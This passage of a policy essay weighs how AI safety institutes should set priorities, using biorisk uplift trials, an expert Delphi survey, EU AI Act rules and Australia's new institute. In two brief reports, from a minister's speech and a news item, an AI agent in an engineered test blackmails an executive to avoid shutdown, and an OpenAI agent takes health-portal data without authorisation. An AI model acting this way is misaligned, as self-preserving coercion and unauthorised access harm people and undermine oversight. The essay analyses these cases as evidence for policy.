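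Forecasters can also estimate the whole change in risk directly, without estimating each step. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The median rose to 1.5% when they assumed models had gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The question concerned 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. These numbers are close to Righetti's, but the two sets don't confirm each other because he counts smaller epidemics and only those caused by very small groups. A direct judgement is quicker to collect than a chain of estimates, but it doesn't show which step the expert thinks has changed.

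### What happened when novices tried

Uplift studies test what people can do with the information a model provides. They are most common for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, presumably because reliable estimates are lacking for such rare events, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests. In biology, much depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing a task and find hard to write down. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) lists tacit knowledge, uncertain data and conditions that vary from place to place among the reasons AI's contribution is hard to measure.

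*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices had eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to attempt five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety filters that companies normally add. Participants received safety training but no instruction in laboratory techniques, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

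The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that does not cause disease. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The AI group did better on some smaller measures. About 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the others, and they tended to succeed about six days sooner. They also had a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

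The null result on the main measure is weak evidence that AI made no difference. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%.

The trial provides even less evidence about later models. The models it tested are now more than a year old, and companies launched four new frontier models while it was running, according to METR. Participants had only four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, so more practised users might have got further with the same models. On the other hand, success may have been easier than it would be for a real attacker, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and didn't require anyone to join the tasks into one continuous project. The trial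 also covered only novices. Finding out whether AI helps teams of experts design something new would take a much harder study.

The trial's null result mostly suggests that hands-on skill was still a serious obstacle in mid-2025. A later model or a better user might get past it, so an institute with a focus on "demonstrable risks" would be hasty to move staff out of biology because of this result. METR recommends running trials like this about twice a year. The first one cost $1.9 million and took four people's full attention for over a year. At that price, two a year would use more than a third of the American centre's maximum budget on one threat in one domain.

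### What 272 experts expected

Estimates of some risks, such as AI concentrating political power or widening inequality, rely mostly on expert judgement because no laboratory trial could measure them. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to estimate 24 AI risks on a common scale. The risks came from an earlier review of 74 frameworks and ranged from toxic content and fraud to AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

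For each risk they felt qualified to judge, experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, according to how likely each level was between 2025 and 2030. Someone who put 15 points on "catastrophic" was giving it a 15% chance. The levels covered ten types of harm, two of which appear here:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
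| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

The other types included damage to the environment, civil rights, democratic norms and privacy. According to MIT FutureTech, a research group behind the study, experts were to use the highest level that applied if a risk could cause several types of harm. A risk could therefore count as catastrophic without killing anyone, for example by causing a global collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues call the levels "severity", but the levels measure total harm, or scale.

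Experts answered for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within the five years. The table shows the five risks with the highest expected severity, with 95% intervals for the averages in brackets.

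| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

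"Dangerous capabilities" means AI systems with abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or the system itself. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. The order within the table means very little, since the mean scores differ by at most 0.05 on a five-point scale and the intervals overlap.

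With mitigations, the expected severity of all 24 risks fell, but each still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, and five had a chance above 10%. The chance was 12% for dangerous capabilities, for weapons and cyberattacks, and for environmental harm, and 11% for power centralisation and for inequality and unemployment. The British, American and European bodies do not include environmental harm or power centralisation in their published domains.

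Experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe under "pragmatic" measures fell by more than half for competitive dynamics and by about two-fifths for power centralisation. Saeri and colleagues caution against concluding that experts think a race is easier to restrain than a concentration of power. They described the measures only briefly, so one expert may have pictured a treaty and another a code of conduct. They also didn't ask which measures would work or what they would cost, so the study can't show where an institute's additional spending would do the most good.

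The experts also scored seven groups on how vulnerable each is to the risks and how responsible each is for dealing with them. They rated AI users and members of the public affected by AI as the most vulnerable, with typical scores of 4 or 5 out of 5 on nearly every risk. Companies that supply computing power and data scored about 2 on most risks. The experts assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies, meaning governments, regulators and standards organisations. They also rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable of 14 economic sectors.

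### How reliable are the experts' probabilities?

Panel members needed at least two years' relevant experience or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. They declared their own areas of expertise, and some nominated themselves through a public form. Saeri and colleagues warn that such people may worry about AI more than other experts do, particularly about the risks they have chosen to study. About 79% came from Europe or North America. Only 12 worked in government and nine at frontier AI companies. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel also included staff of the British and South Korean institutes. An institute that cites the study to support its priorities may therefore be citing, in part, the opinions of its own colleagues.

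The number of experts who judged each risk varied widely. As many as 163 claimed knowledge of AI's lack of transparency, but only 34 claimed knowledge of environmental harm. The ranking of environmental harm among the five most persistent risks is therefore based on few experts' judgments.

Experts agreed fairly well about who is extremely vulnerable but differed sharply over how likely catastrophe is. The intervals in the table don't show this disagreement, because they measure uncertainty about the average rather than the spread of individual answers. On AI systems that pursue their own goals, for example, some experts considered the risk implausible with current designs, while others thought it might be unlikely but could turn catastrophic very quickly. When everyone on the panel could choose three top concerns from the full list, no more than 27% chose any one risk. Overreliance on AI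 ranked eighth among those concerns but twentieth by severity.

The scale may also distort the ranking. It sets the threshold for "catastrophic" at either a million deaths or a $100 billion loss, which implies a value of $100,000 per death. Righetti treats 12,000 deaths as equivalent to about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million each. By his valuation, the financial threshold is about eighty times lower than the threshold for deaths. A 20% chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks might mainly reflect cyberattacks that cause large financial losses, and the average doesn't show how much of the 20% they account for.

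Readers also cannot combine the risks as if they were independent, because they overlap. One AI-assisted biological attack, for example, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability and warn against inferring a high one.

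They describe their figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. They also judge the figures consistent with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. This is a loose check, since true values of 1% and 10% would both pass.

The laboratory trial offers a rare chance to compare expert forecasts with a result. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict it. The table gives the median forecasts for the share of novices who would complete the three central tasks:

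| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, made the least accurate forecasts. The groups were small and this was a single trial, so the result doesn't prove that specialists forecast badly in general. But it fits earlier research, cited by Saeri and colleagues, in which domain experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did.

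Parry and colleagues also asked about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%. After learning the trial's result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a later trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, respondents only about doubled their estimates of the risk, presumably because laboratory work is only one of several steps toward an outbreak.

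An institute can reasonably use the Delphi results to notice a risk it has neglected, such as power centralisation, but it would be a mistake to move staff because one risk scored two or three percentage points above another.

### Numbers or scenarios?

People who favour numerical estimates don't usually claim precision. Caputo and colleagues argue that the estimates connect a dangerous ability to the harm it might cause, and show whether a safeguard makes that harm less likely or less severe. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power already use numerical estimates in this way. Estimates also help people find the source of a disagreement. If one analyst calls the risk of bioterrorism "serious" and another calls it "modest", they may not know why they differ. With Righetti's six quantities, they might find that they agree about laboratory skills and disagree only about how many people would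 try, and they could then look for evidence on that point.

The argument against numerical estimates is that they can seem well-founded when they are mostly guesswork. Righetti himself cites two scholars of nuclear terrorism, Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, who reached very different conclusions with similar models. Forecasters also have little chance to learn from their mistakes when events are rare, since a decade without one is consistent with a wide range of estimates.

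Some harms may not make sense to quantify. Caputo and colleagues give damage to fundamental rights and to the information environment as examples, and think the severity of a loss of control is very hard to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so much. For harms like these, they recommend scenarios, in which analysts describe in advance what the full harm would look like and treat partial signs of it as lower levels of risk. For election manipulation, the highest level might be a country in which voters can no longer agree on who won, and a lower one might be fake recordings that mislead voters in a single region. Officials can watch for the lower level without having to know the probability of the higher one. But scenarios are hard to compare across domains, and a vivid one may attract more attention than it deserves.

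Institutes can combine the two approaches. Specialists in terrorism risk, whose work Righetti reviews, recommend using simple models, consulting a range of experts, and writing down the reasoning behind each number. Caputo and colleagues would add a safety margin that grows with the measurement error and the severity of the harm. Righetti's central estimate for the probability of an engineered epidemic is 1% a year, with a range of 0.15% to 13%, so a cautious institute would plan for a probability well above 1%.

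## How should widespread harm be weighed against severe harm?

Officials who accept the same risk estimates may still set different priorities because they disagree about whether it is worse to harm many people a little or a few people badly. Much of the argument about what AI safety institutes are for stems from this disagreement, although the people on each side usually dispute the estimates too.

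### Three meanings of reach

The reach of a harm can mean the number of people harmed, the variety of groups they belong to, or how much the harm is concentrated on those least able to bear it. These measures often rank risks differently. The hypothetical cases below are all set in a country of 60 million people.

| Case | Number harmed | Variety of groups | Concentration on those least able to bear it |
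|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use cloned voices to steal £20 from each victim | 5 million a year | High: all ages and regions | Low |
| A biased system wrongly cuts benefits by £300 a month | 20,000 a year | Low: one ethnic minority | High |
| Chatbots encourage teenagers to harm themselves | 3,000 a year | Medium: one age group, but all classes and regions | High |
| An attacker releases an engineered virus (likelihood 1 in 1,000 a year) | 100,000 deaths if it happens | High: anyone can catch it | Medium: the old and the ill suffer most |

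The fraud ranks far above the other risks by number of victims. The attack's rank depends on whether the institute counts the 100,000 people it would kill if it happened or the average of 100 deaths a year, given a likelihood of 1 in 1,000 a year. The average puts it last. A more basic problem with number as a separate criterion is that scale already includes it, so an institute that scores each risk for both is counting the same people twice.

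Giving more weight to harms that affect a wider variety of people favours the fraud and the attack. One reason to do this is that when a disaster strikes one region or trade, the rest of the country can help it recover, but a harm that strikes everyone at once leaves fewer people to help. However, this criterion by design gives less weight to harms concentrated in a minority. Software that cut the benefits of 20,000 people at random would score higher than software that did the same to 20,000 members of one ethnic group, although most people would think the second system worse.

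Ranking harms by how concentrated they are puts the benefit cuts and the chatbots at the top. A household that lives on £900 a month and loses £300 may miss its rent, while a household on £6,000 would probably cope. Children may not recognise dangerous advice, and they cannot vote for anyone who would act on it. *Seizing the ‘AI moment’* (Davies and Birtwistle, 2023), an article for the Ada Lovelace Institute, gives two real examples: fake pornographic images overwhelmingly harm women, and poor labour practices in the AI supply chain mainly affect low-income workers in the Global South. It concludes that nobody can say which harms are most significant without first asking "safety for whom, and from what?"

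Giving extra weight to concentrated harm can also lead to double counting. If an analyst's severity estimate already reflects what £300 means to a poor household, extra weight for poverty counts the same effect twice. The extra weight makes more sense as a response to unfairness, for example because the same people suffer one harm after another and have no way to complain. The Delphi panel's vulnerability ratings are too coarse to help identify such people, because the groups it rated most vulnerable, AI users and affected members of the public, include almost everybody.

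### How the EU AI Act turns reach into law

European legislators have had to turn reach into something a court could apply. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 3*, "risk" combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and reach plays no part. It appears instead in the definition of "systemic risk", which matters because models that carry such a risk are subject to the Act's strictest duties for general-purpose AI. A systemic risk must meet all of these conditions:

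1. It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
3. It can spread at scale along the value chain, which is the series of businesses that build on a model and pass on the results.

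Because of the "or" in the second condition, a model used by very few people can still pose a systemic risk if it could help someone start an epidemic. Wide reach can also satisfy the condition without proven harm. But the first condition excludes harms that aren't specific to the most advanced models, even if they affect millions. For example, a benefits agency can discriminate using quite simple software, and criminals can clone voices with a cheap specialised tool, so neither harm is a systemic risk. Harm to teenagers from chatbots is harder to classify, since an older and weaker chatbot can also give a child terrible advice.

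Annex XIII of the EU AI Act sets a numerical threshold for a model's reach. A model normally comes under the Act's systemic-risk rules because of the computing power used to train it, and is presumed to qualify above 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). The European Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, and must consider seven criteria listed in the annex. Five concern the model itself: its number of parameters, training data, training compute, types of input and output, and test results. The other two concern its users. The Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to it. It must also consider the number of registered end-users, but the annex sets no threshold for them.

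A company can look up its number of registered users, whereas nobody can count a model's victims in advance. But the number of registered users is a crude measure of reach. A model available to 10,000 small bakeries would trigger the presumption, while a companion chatbot with five million teenage users and no business customers would not. For the chatbot, the Commission would have to build its case from the end-user figure and the other criteria. Neither count measures variety or concentration.

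The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, did not change the definition of systemic risk or Annex XIII, so both still apply.

Other parts of the Act differ on how far a harm must extend. One death, serious harm to one person's health, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure is enough for a "serious incident". A "widespread infringement" must harm people's collective interests in at least two member states besides the one where it began, or involve the same operator causing the same kind of harm in at least three member states at once. Discrimination against a minority that lives in a single country could therefore be a serious breach of the law without being a widespread infringement.

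For one concentrated harm, the legislators chose a ban instead of thresholds. Since 2 December 2026, the amended Act has prohibited AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, if the provider intended that use or failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The European Union justified the ban by the lasting psychological harm to victims, "in particular women", and by the scale of the abuse. The same amendments delayed the Act's rules for many high-risk uses until December 2027, partly because technical standards were late. Those rules cover several kinds of decision in which bias does the most damage, so some minorities will wait longer for protection, while the rules on systemic risk already apply.

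### The case for putting catastrophes first

The dispute over priorities usually sets catastrophic risks against present harms. This is not quite the same as severe against widespread, since a chatbot that contributes to a teenager's death has caused a present harm that could hardly be more severe. But most present harms in the debate, such as scams and unfair decisions, are less severe for each victim than death, and most catastrophes in it would kill many people. People who would put catastrophes first rely on these premises:

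- Nobody can undo the worst catastrophes.
- Catastrophes make up most of the expected harm from AI, even if each is unlikely.
- Researchers cannot wait to study a catastrophe after it has happened.

The premise about irreversibility is less decisive than it looks, because some widespread harms are irreversible too. A bank can refund a stolen £20, but nobody can bring back the teenager, just as nobody can bring back the victims of an epidemic. Davies and Birtwistle also warn that societies may lock themselves into harmful technologies and markets without noticing. The premise is much stronger when it concerns whole societies. Survivors of nearly every disaster in history have rebuilt and changed their rules, but neither would be possible after human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI. This is a reason to treat the most extreme outcomes as a separate category, but it does not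 apply to a cyberattack that costs $100 billion, which a rich country could recover from.

Suppose a catastrophe would kill 10 million people and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. Its expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year. If present uses of AI caused 500 deaths a year, the catastrophe would matter 20 times as much. If its likelihood were only 1 in 100,000 a year, its expected toll would be 100 deaths a year, and the present harms would matter more. The break-even point is 500 ÷ 10,000,000, or 1 in 20,000 a year. An institute only needs to judge whether the likelihood is above or below that point, which it can do without knowing the exact figure.

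The break-even point falls as the imagined catastrophe grows. For an event that killed all eight billion people, it would be 1 in 16 million a year, and no historical record or model test could show that the actual likelihood is lower. The argument from expected harm is therefore strongest where there is least evidence to check it. That is a good reason not to let the argument decide everything, but it doesn't justify treating an unmeasured likelihood as zero. Even a correct figure for expected harm wouldn't show how much of that harm an institute could prevent.

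In *AI Safety Forum*, a July 2026 speech, Andrew Charlton, Australia's assistant minister for technology, argued that governments must respond to frontier risks they "cannot yet fully evidence", because the chance to get ahead of them may have gone by the time the evidence is undeniable. One of his examples was a test in which an AI agent ran the email of a fictional company. The agent found that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and in 96% of trials it resorted to blackmail. Charlton stressed that the researchers had deliberately engineered the situation.

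Davies and Birtwistle objected in 2023 that a definition of safety based mainly on extreme risks would direct money and attention only to "challenges that remain speculative". The objection was fair then but is weaker now. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent took information without authorisation from a public statistics portal belonging to Australia's Medicare health system (McGuirk 2026, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*). The breach fell far short of a catastrophe, and the information is now public, but an AI agent did do something its developer had not authorised. The case also slightly weakens the premise that evidence comes too late, because it suggests that at least some failures of control happen on a small scale first. An institute that studied only catastrophes might miss such warnings.

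### The case for putting present harms first

People who would start with present harms rely mainly on these claims:

- The harms are certain and well documented.
- They fall on people who have little power to protect themselves, while frontier risks already have rich and influential backers.
- They depend on how people use AI more than on how advanced it is, so an institute that looks only at frontier models will miss many of them.

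Oliver Marsh makes a large part of this case in *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, a response to the 2023 Bletchley summit written for AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group that investigates automated decisions. He cites harmful decisions about welfare payments, credit scores, policing and education. Those on the other side reply that a harm that is certain can still be smaller than the expected harm from an unlikely catastrophe. Which harms get documented also depends partly on where people have looked. Marsh's evidence shows that the harms are real, which few people dispute, but not how large they are compared with other risks.

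Marsh also says that existing harms "are not novel, and don't demand innovation", and that they call instead for closer adherence to human rights. This weakens the case for an institute taking them on, because if agencies are ignoring existing rights, a court or regulator may do more good than a body without powers of enforcement. Marsh does suggest some work that suits an institute. Its auditors could examine a model's environmental effects and the treatment of the workers who labelled its data, and its researchers could study how citizens' assemblies might influence the development of AI. This would be new research and would compete for staff with tests for cyber misuse.

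The claim about power is probably the strongest part of the case. Marsh describes workers in Kenya who earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour labelling disturbing content for ChatGPT, and residents of Quilicura in Chile, where a Google data centre could increase the risk of drought. Neither group has much influence over a technology company. Marsh reports that technology companies spent €113 million in a year lobbying the EU, while one of the main philanthropic funds in the field spends about €2 million a year on advocacy for human rights and democracy. He argues that a government should act as a counterweight.

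The figures show a large gap between industry and civil society, but not between people worried about catastrophes and people worried about present harms. Companies lobby on many subjects, and they may spend some of that money resisting rules on frontier models. The possible victims of a catastrophe, such as the millions of people who might die in a future epidemic, also lack a voice. They can't organise because nobody yet knows who they are, whereas a family that has lost its benefits can at least look for a lawyer or a journalist. So the argument supports public attention to any harm that lobbyists neglect, including some catastrophic ones.

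The claim about use is also well supported. Davies and Birtwistle point out that systems far behind the frontier can cause unexpected harm when an organisation uses them in a new setting, particularly if it has not tested them or consulted the people affected. An institute that waits for a new frontier model will learn nothing about a ten-year-old scoring system in a housing office. Some public body should examine that system, but an institute whose staff specialise in frontier models may not be the right one.

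Davies and Birtwistle welcome public investment in understanding the most advanced systems, and Marsh accepts that governments should pay attention to national security risks even when they are speculative. They object to the proportion of attention these risks receive, so the practical dispute is over how an institute should divide its effort between severe and widespread harms.

### A reserved share for each

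One response is to reserve part of the budget for each kind of harm and choose projects within each part separately. An institute might, for example, commit 60% of its staff time to catastrophic risks, 25% to present harms, and 15% to unplanned work. Officials would then have to agree only on the shares, not on how many unfair benefit decisions equal one death. Setting the shares is still a judgement about values, but it is easier to explain in public and to revise.

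Reserving a share of resources for each kind of harm also protects slow work from urgent work. When a company is about to launch a model, managers are tempted to move everyone onto the launch tests, which can leave a two-year study of teenagers and chatbots without staff. After a scandal about a chatbot, they may instead move people away from research on severe harms. The first few people to examine a subject also tend to find its most obvious faults, so an institute that assigns a fiftieth researcher to biology before assigning a first to children's safety is probably missing problems that would be easy to find.

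Davies and Birtwistle go further and argue that the choice "need not be a zero-sum game", because testing before release, holding developers to account and involving the public would all help against many kinds of harm. They are partly right. An agreement that gives an institute early access to a chatbot lets its staff test both how the model responds to a suicidal teenager and whether it gives useful advice on growing a pathogen, and much of the testing software could be the same. But judging the answers requires people with different training, so the institute still has to decide how much of its budget to spend on virologists and how much on child psychologists.

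Any particular split of the budget is hard to justify. If catastrophic risks account for nearly all the expected harm an institute could prevent, reserving a quarter of its budget for present harms leads to avoidable deaths. But if the forecasts of catastrophe are badly wrong, most of the remaining money is wasted. Splitting the budget limits the damage from either mistake, which makes it sensible for officials who cannot tell which one they are making. It suits large institutes better than small ones, because half of a hundred researchers can cover several subjects, while half of ten may be too few to cover one well.

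### Australia's new institute

Australia recently had this argument in public, over an institute with very little money. The government announced the institute in November 2025 with A$29.9 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year (ABC News, 2026). Repeating the biology trial with novices would use more than a quarter of a year's budget. *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026) puts Singapore's budget at about A$11 million a year and Canada's at about A$50 million over five years.

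By March 2026 three groups were competing to shape Australia's AI safety institute, according to Crikey's *Australia is Getting an AI Safety Institute* (2026). The article discussed whether the institute should focus on future risks, present dangers or work with its foreign counterparts. In May ABC News reported that some experts wanted it to focus heavily on frontier models and what they might later be able to do, while others wanted it to deal with discrimination, privacy breaches, scams, unsafe products and opaque decisions. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told ABC News that with so little funding the institute would struggle to give meaningful support and advice.

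Walsh had also spoken about present harm, warning in February that a lack of rules was putting young people at risk of being "sacrificed for the profits of big tech" (Bello y Villarino and Fraser, 2026, *Australia's official plan for AI safety*). Weatherall's list of harms already affecting Australians includes scams, voice cloning, apps that produce fake nude images, and chatbots that have isolated teenagers.

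Supporters of a frontier focus can point to a gap in responsibility. The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* notes that Australia has regulators for medical devices and aviation, but nobody is responsible for the risks of general-purpose AI. It assigns responsibility for unlikely but catastrophic events to the national security community. It also reports that between 78% and 93% of the experts in an assessment of AI risks rated the government's measures inadequate. This shows that the experts see a problem, but not that a small testing body would be best placed to fix it.

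Under the government's National AI Plan, the institute must work on both "upstream" risks, which come from what models can do and how developers build and train them, and "downstream" harms, which people experience when someone uses an AI system. This division differs from the one between catastrophes and present harms, because an upstream fault can cause downstream harm now. A chatbot's tendency to encourage self-harm is one example, and a team that finds it before release helps with both parts of the institute's remit.

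In his July speech, Charlton described "two horizons" of AI safety. The near horizon includes children's use of chatbots, the surveillance of workers and automated decisions about welfare. The far one includes biological risks, mass persuasion and AI systems that pursue goals people did not intend. He said that good policy keeps both in view "without letting either one crowd out the other". But he described the near horizon as the work of consumer protection, regulation and service design, and presented the institute as the body for understanding the frontier. The two projects he singled out fit that description. One, with the Gradient Institute, examines what can go wrong when many AI agents interact. The other, led by the national science agency CSIRO, studies how people can oversee highly capable systems.

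According to Weatherall, Kate Conroy, who heads the institute, told the same forum that the institute would work on both frontier risks and immediate harms, with attention to the most marginalised people. Australia's AI Safety Institute says on its website that it focuses on advanced and frontier models but also monitors the real effects of AI on families, communities and businesses. None of these statements specifies what share of money or staff will go to frontier risks or to immediate harms, so an outsider cannot tell how the institute will balance them.

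Leaving near-term harms to regulators works only if the regulators act. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* leaves existing agencies responsible for AI harms in their own fields, with the institute as an adviser. In July, ministers announced priorities that included online safety, privacy, work, consumer protection and the government's own automated decisions. Henry Fraser, of Queensland University of Technology's law school, replied that most of these were old policies the government had neglected. An official inquiry had recommended rules for automated decisions in July 2023, after Robodebt, a scheme in which the government used a crude automated calculation to demand money that many welfare recipients did not owe. Robodebt required no frontier model, and it harmed people with very little power to resist. If regulators are slow to deal with the next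 such scheme, an institute focused on frontier AI won't do it for them.

The Medicare breach then shifted policy further towards frontier AI. In November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a separate regulator that would enforce standards on all frontier AI companies operating in Australia. Companies would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks and quickly report incidents in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. As far as McGuirk's report shows, the breach injured nobody, yet it led to a stronger promise of enforcement than years of evidence about unfair automated decisions had. One could defend that response as acting on an early warning, but it also resembles the pattern Marsh complained of, in which a new and dramatic risk gets attention that older harms do not.

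### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics often say that warnings about human extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with about 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They showed people different accounts of AI, including some that presented it as a catastrophic risk, and then asked how concerned they were about various dangers. Participants worried more about present problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses than about existential risk, and reading the warnings did not reduce their concern about present problems.

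This study had a large sample and is good evidence against a simple version of the complaint, that people who hear about extinction stop caring about discrimination. Hoes described the result cautiously in a University of Zurich press release, saying that talking about distant dangers does not necessarily make people less alert to the ones they already face.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a test of messages on 1,063 people, concern about AI rose when a message dealt with nearby harms such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. The paper also argues that campaigns centred on extinction have not mobilised the public for long. A government that wanted public support for a larger institute might therefore do well to talk about present harms, even if it planned to spend much of the money on frontier risks.

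A person can become more worried about extinction without becoming less worried about scams, but an institute's budget for a given year is fixed. If an institute with 20 researchers moves three from children's safety to biosecurity, three fewer work on children's safety. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the experiments as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true", which goes too far if the claim concerns money and staff.

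The experiments also involved members of the public, who do not set institutes' budgets. Ministers and senior officials have limited time, and they respond to lobbying, diplomacy and news as well as public opinion. Marsh's complaint was largely about these officials. He thought Britain had used its influence, and the world's attention during a summit, on frontier risks when it could have promoted other work. An online experiment with voters cannot test that claim. Seeing a few warnings once also cannot reproduce how years of news coverage affect what officials consider important.

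Spending on catastrophic risks need not come out of work on present harms, because alarm about frontier models may enlarge the whole budget. Suppose an institute has 20 researchers, five of them working on present harms, and ministers frightened by a new model expand it to 50, with ten on present harms. The share working on present harms falls from 25% to 20%, but the number doubles. Finding out whether alarm expands or reduces work on present harms would require following an institute's staffing in each domain over several years and estimating what it would have been without the alarm. Britain's institute would be an interesting case, since it grew out of a taskforce on frontier models and later took up societal resilience, but bias was also removed from its remit.

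## When should an institute leave a risk to others?

An institute should usually leave a risk to another body if that body can reduce it more effectively and is likely to try. The choice depends on comparative advantage, so the institute should also consider what other work each body could do.

Suppose that phishing, in which criminals send fake messages to trick people out of money or passwords, costs a country £200 million a year. AI-assisted attacks on water companies have an expected cost of £40 million a year. The country's AI safety institute and its banking regulator each have one spare team, and these are the amounts of harm each team could avert in a year:

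| | Phishing | Attacks on water companies |
|---|---|---|
| Institute's team | £6 million | £4 million |
| Regulator's team | £8 million | £0.5 million |

If the regulator takes phishing and the institute takes the water attacks, they avert £12 million of harm. If they swap, they avert £6.5 million. If both work on phishing, suppose they avert £9 million, because they repeat much of each other's work. The institute should therefore work on the water attacks, even though phishing is the larger risk and its team would avert more harm there.

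The first arrangement can be better even if the regulator is worse than the institute at fighting phishing. If the regulator's team could avert only £5 million, that arrangement would still avert £9 million in total, compared with £6.5 million for the swap. The regulator would achieve almost nothing on water, so it gives up very little by working on phishing, whereas the institute would give up the £4 million it could avert on water.

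All this assumes that the regulator does the work. Let *p* be the chance that it does. Using the figures in the table, the expected total averted is 4 + 8*p* million pounds if the institute leaves phishing alone, and 6 + 3*p* million if it takes phishing on. Leaving it is better only when *p* is above 40%. Australian officials might put the chance below 40% for automated welfare decisions, given how slowly the government acted after Robodebt.

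### What a government institute does best

A government institute's clearest advantage is access to classified knowledge, but less of the work depends on it than one might expect. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that detailed risk modelling often requires highly sensitive information about specific paths to harm and who might take them. For example, an intelligence officer may know that a certain group has the scientists it needs but has failed to buy a piece of equipment. Evaluators would then learn little from testing whether a model could teach biology to that group.

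*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) warns against overestimating the need for security clearance. Much of designing biological tests involves harmless abilities, such as helping someone troubleshoot a laboratory method. A university could write the test questions for these abilities, and the institute could still judge what a high score means for a group that the security services are watching.

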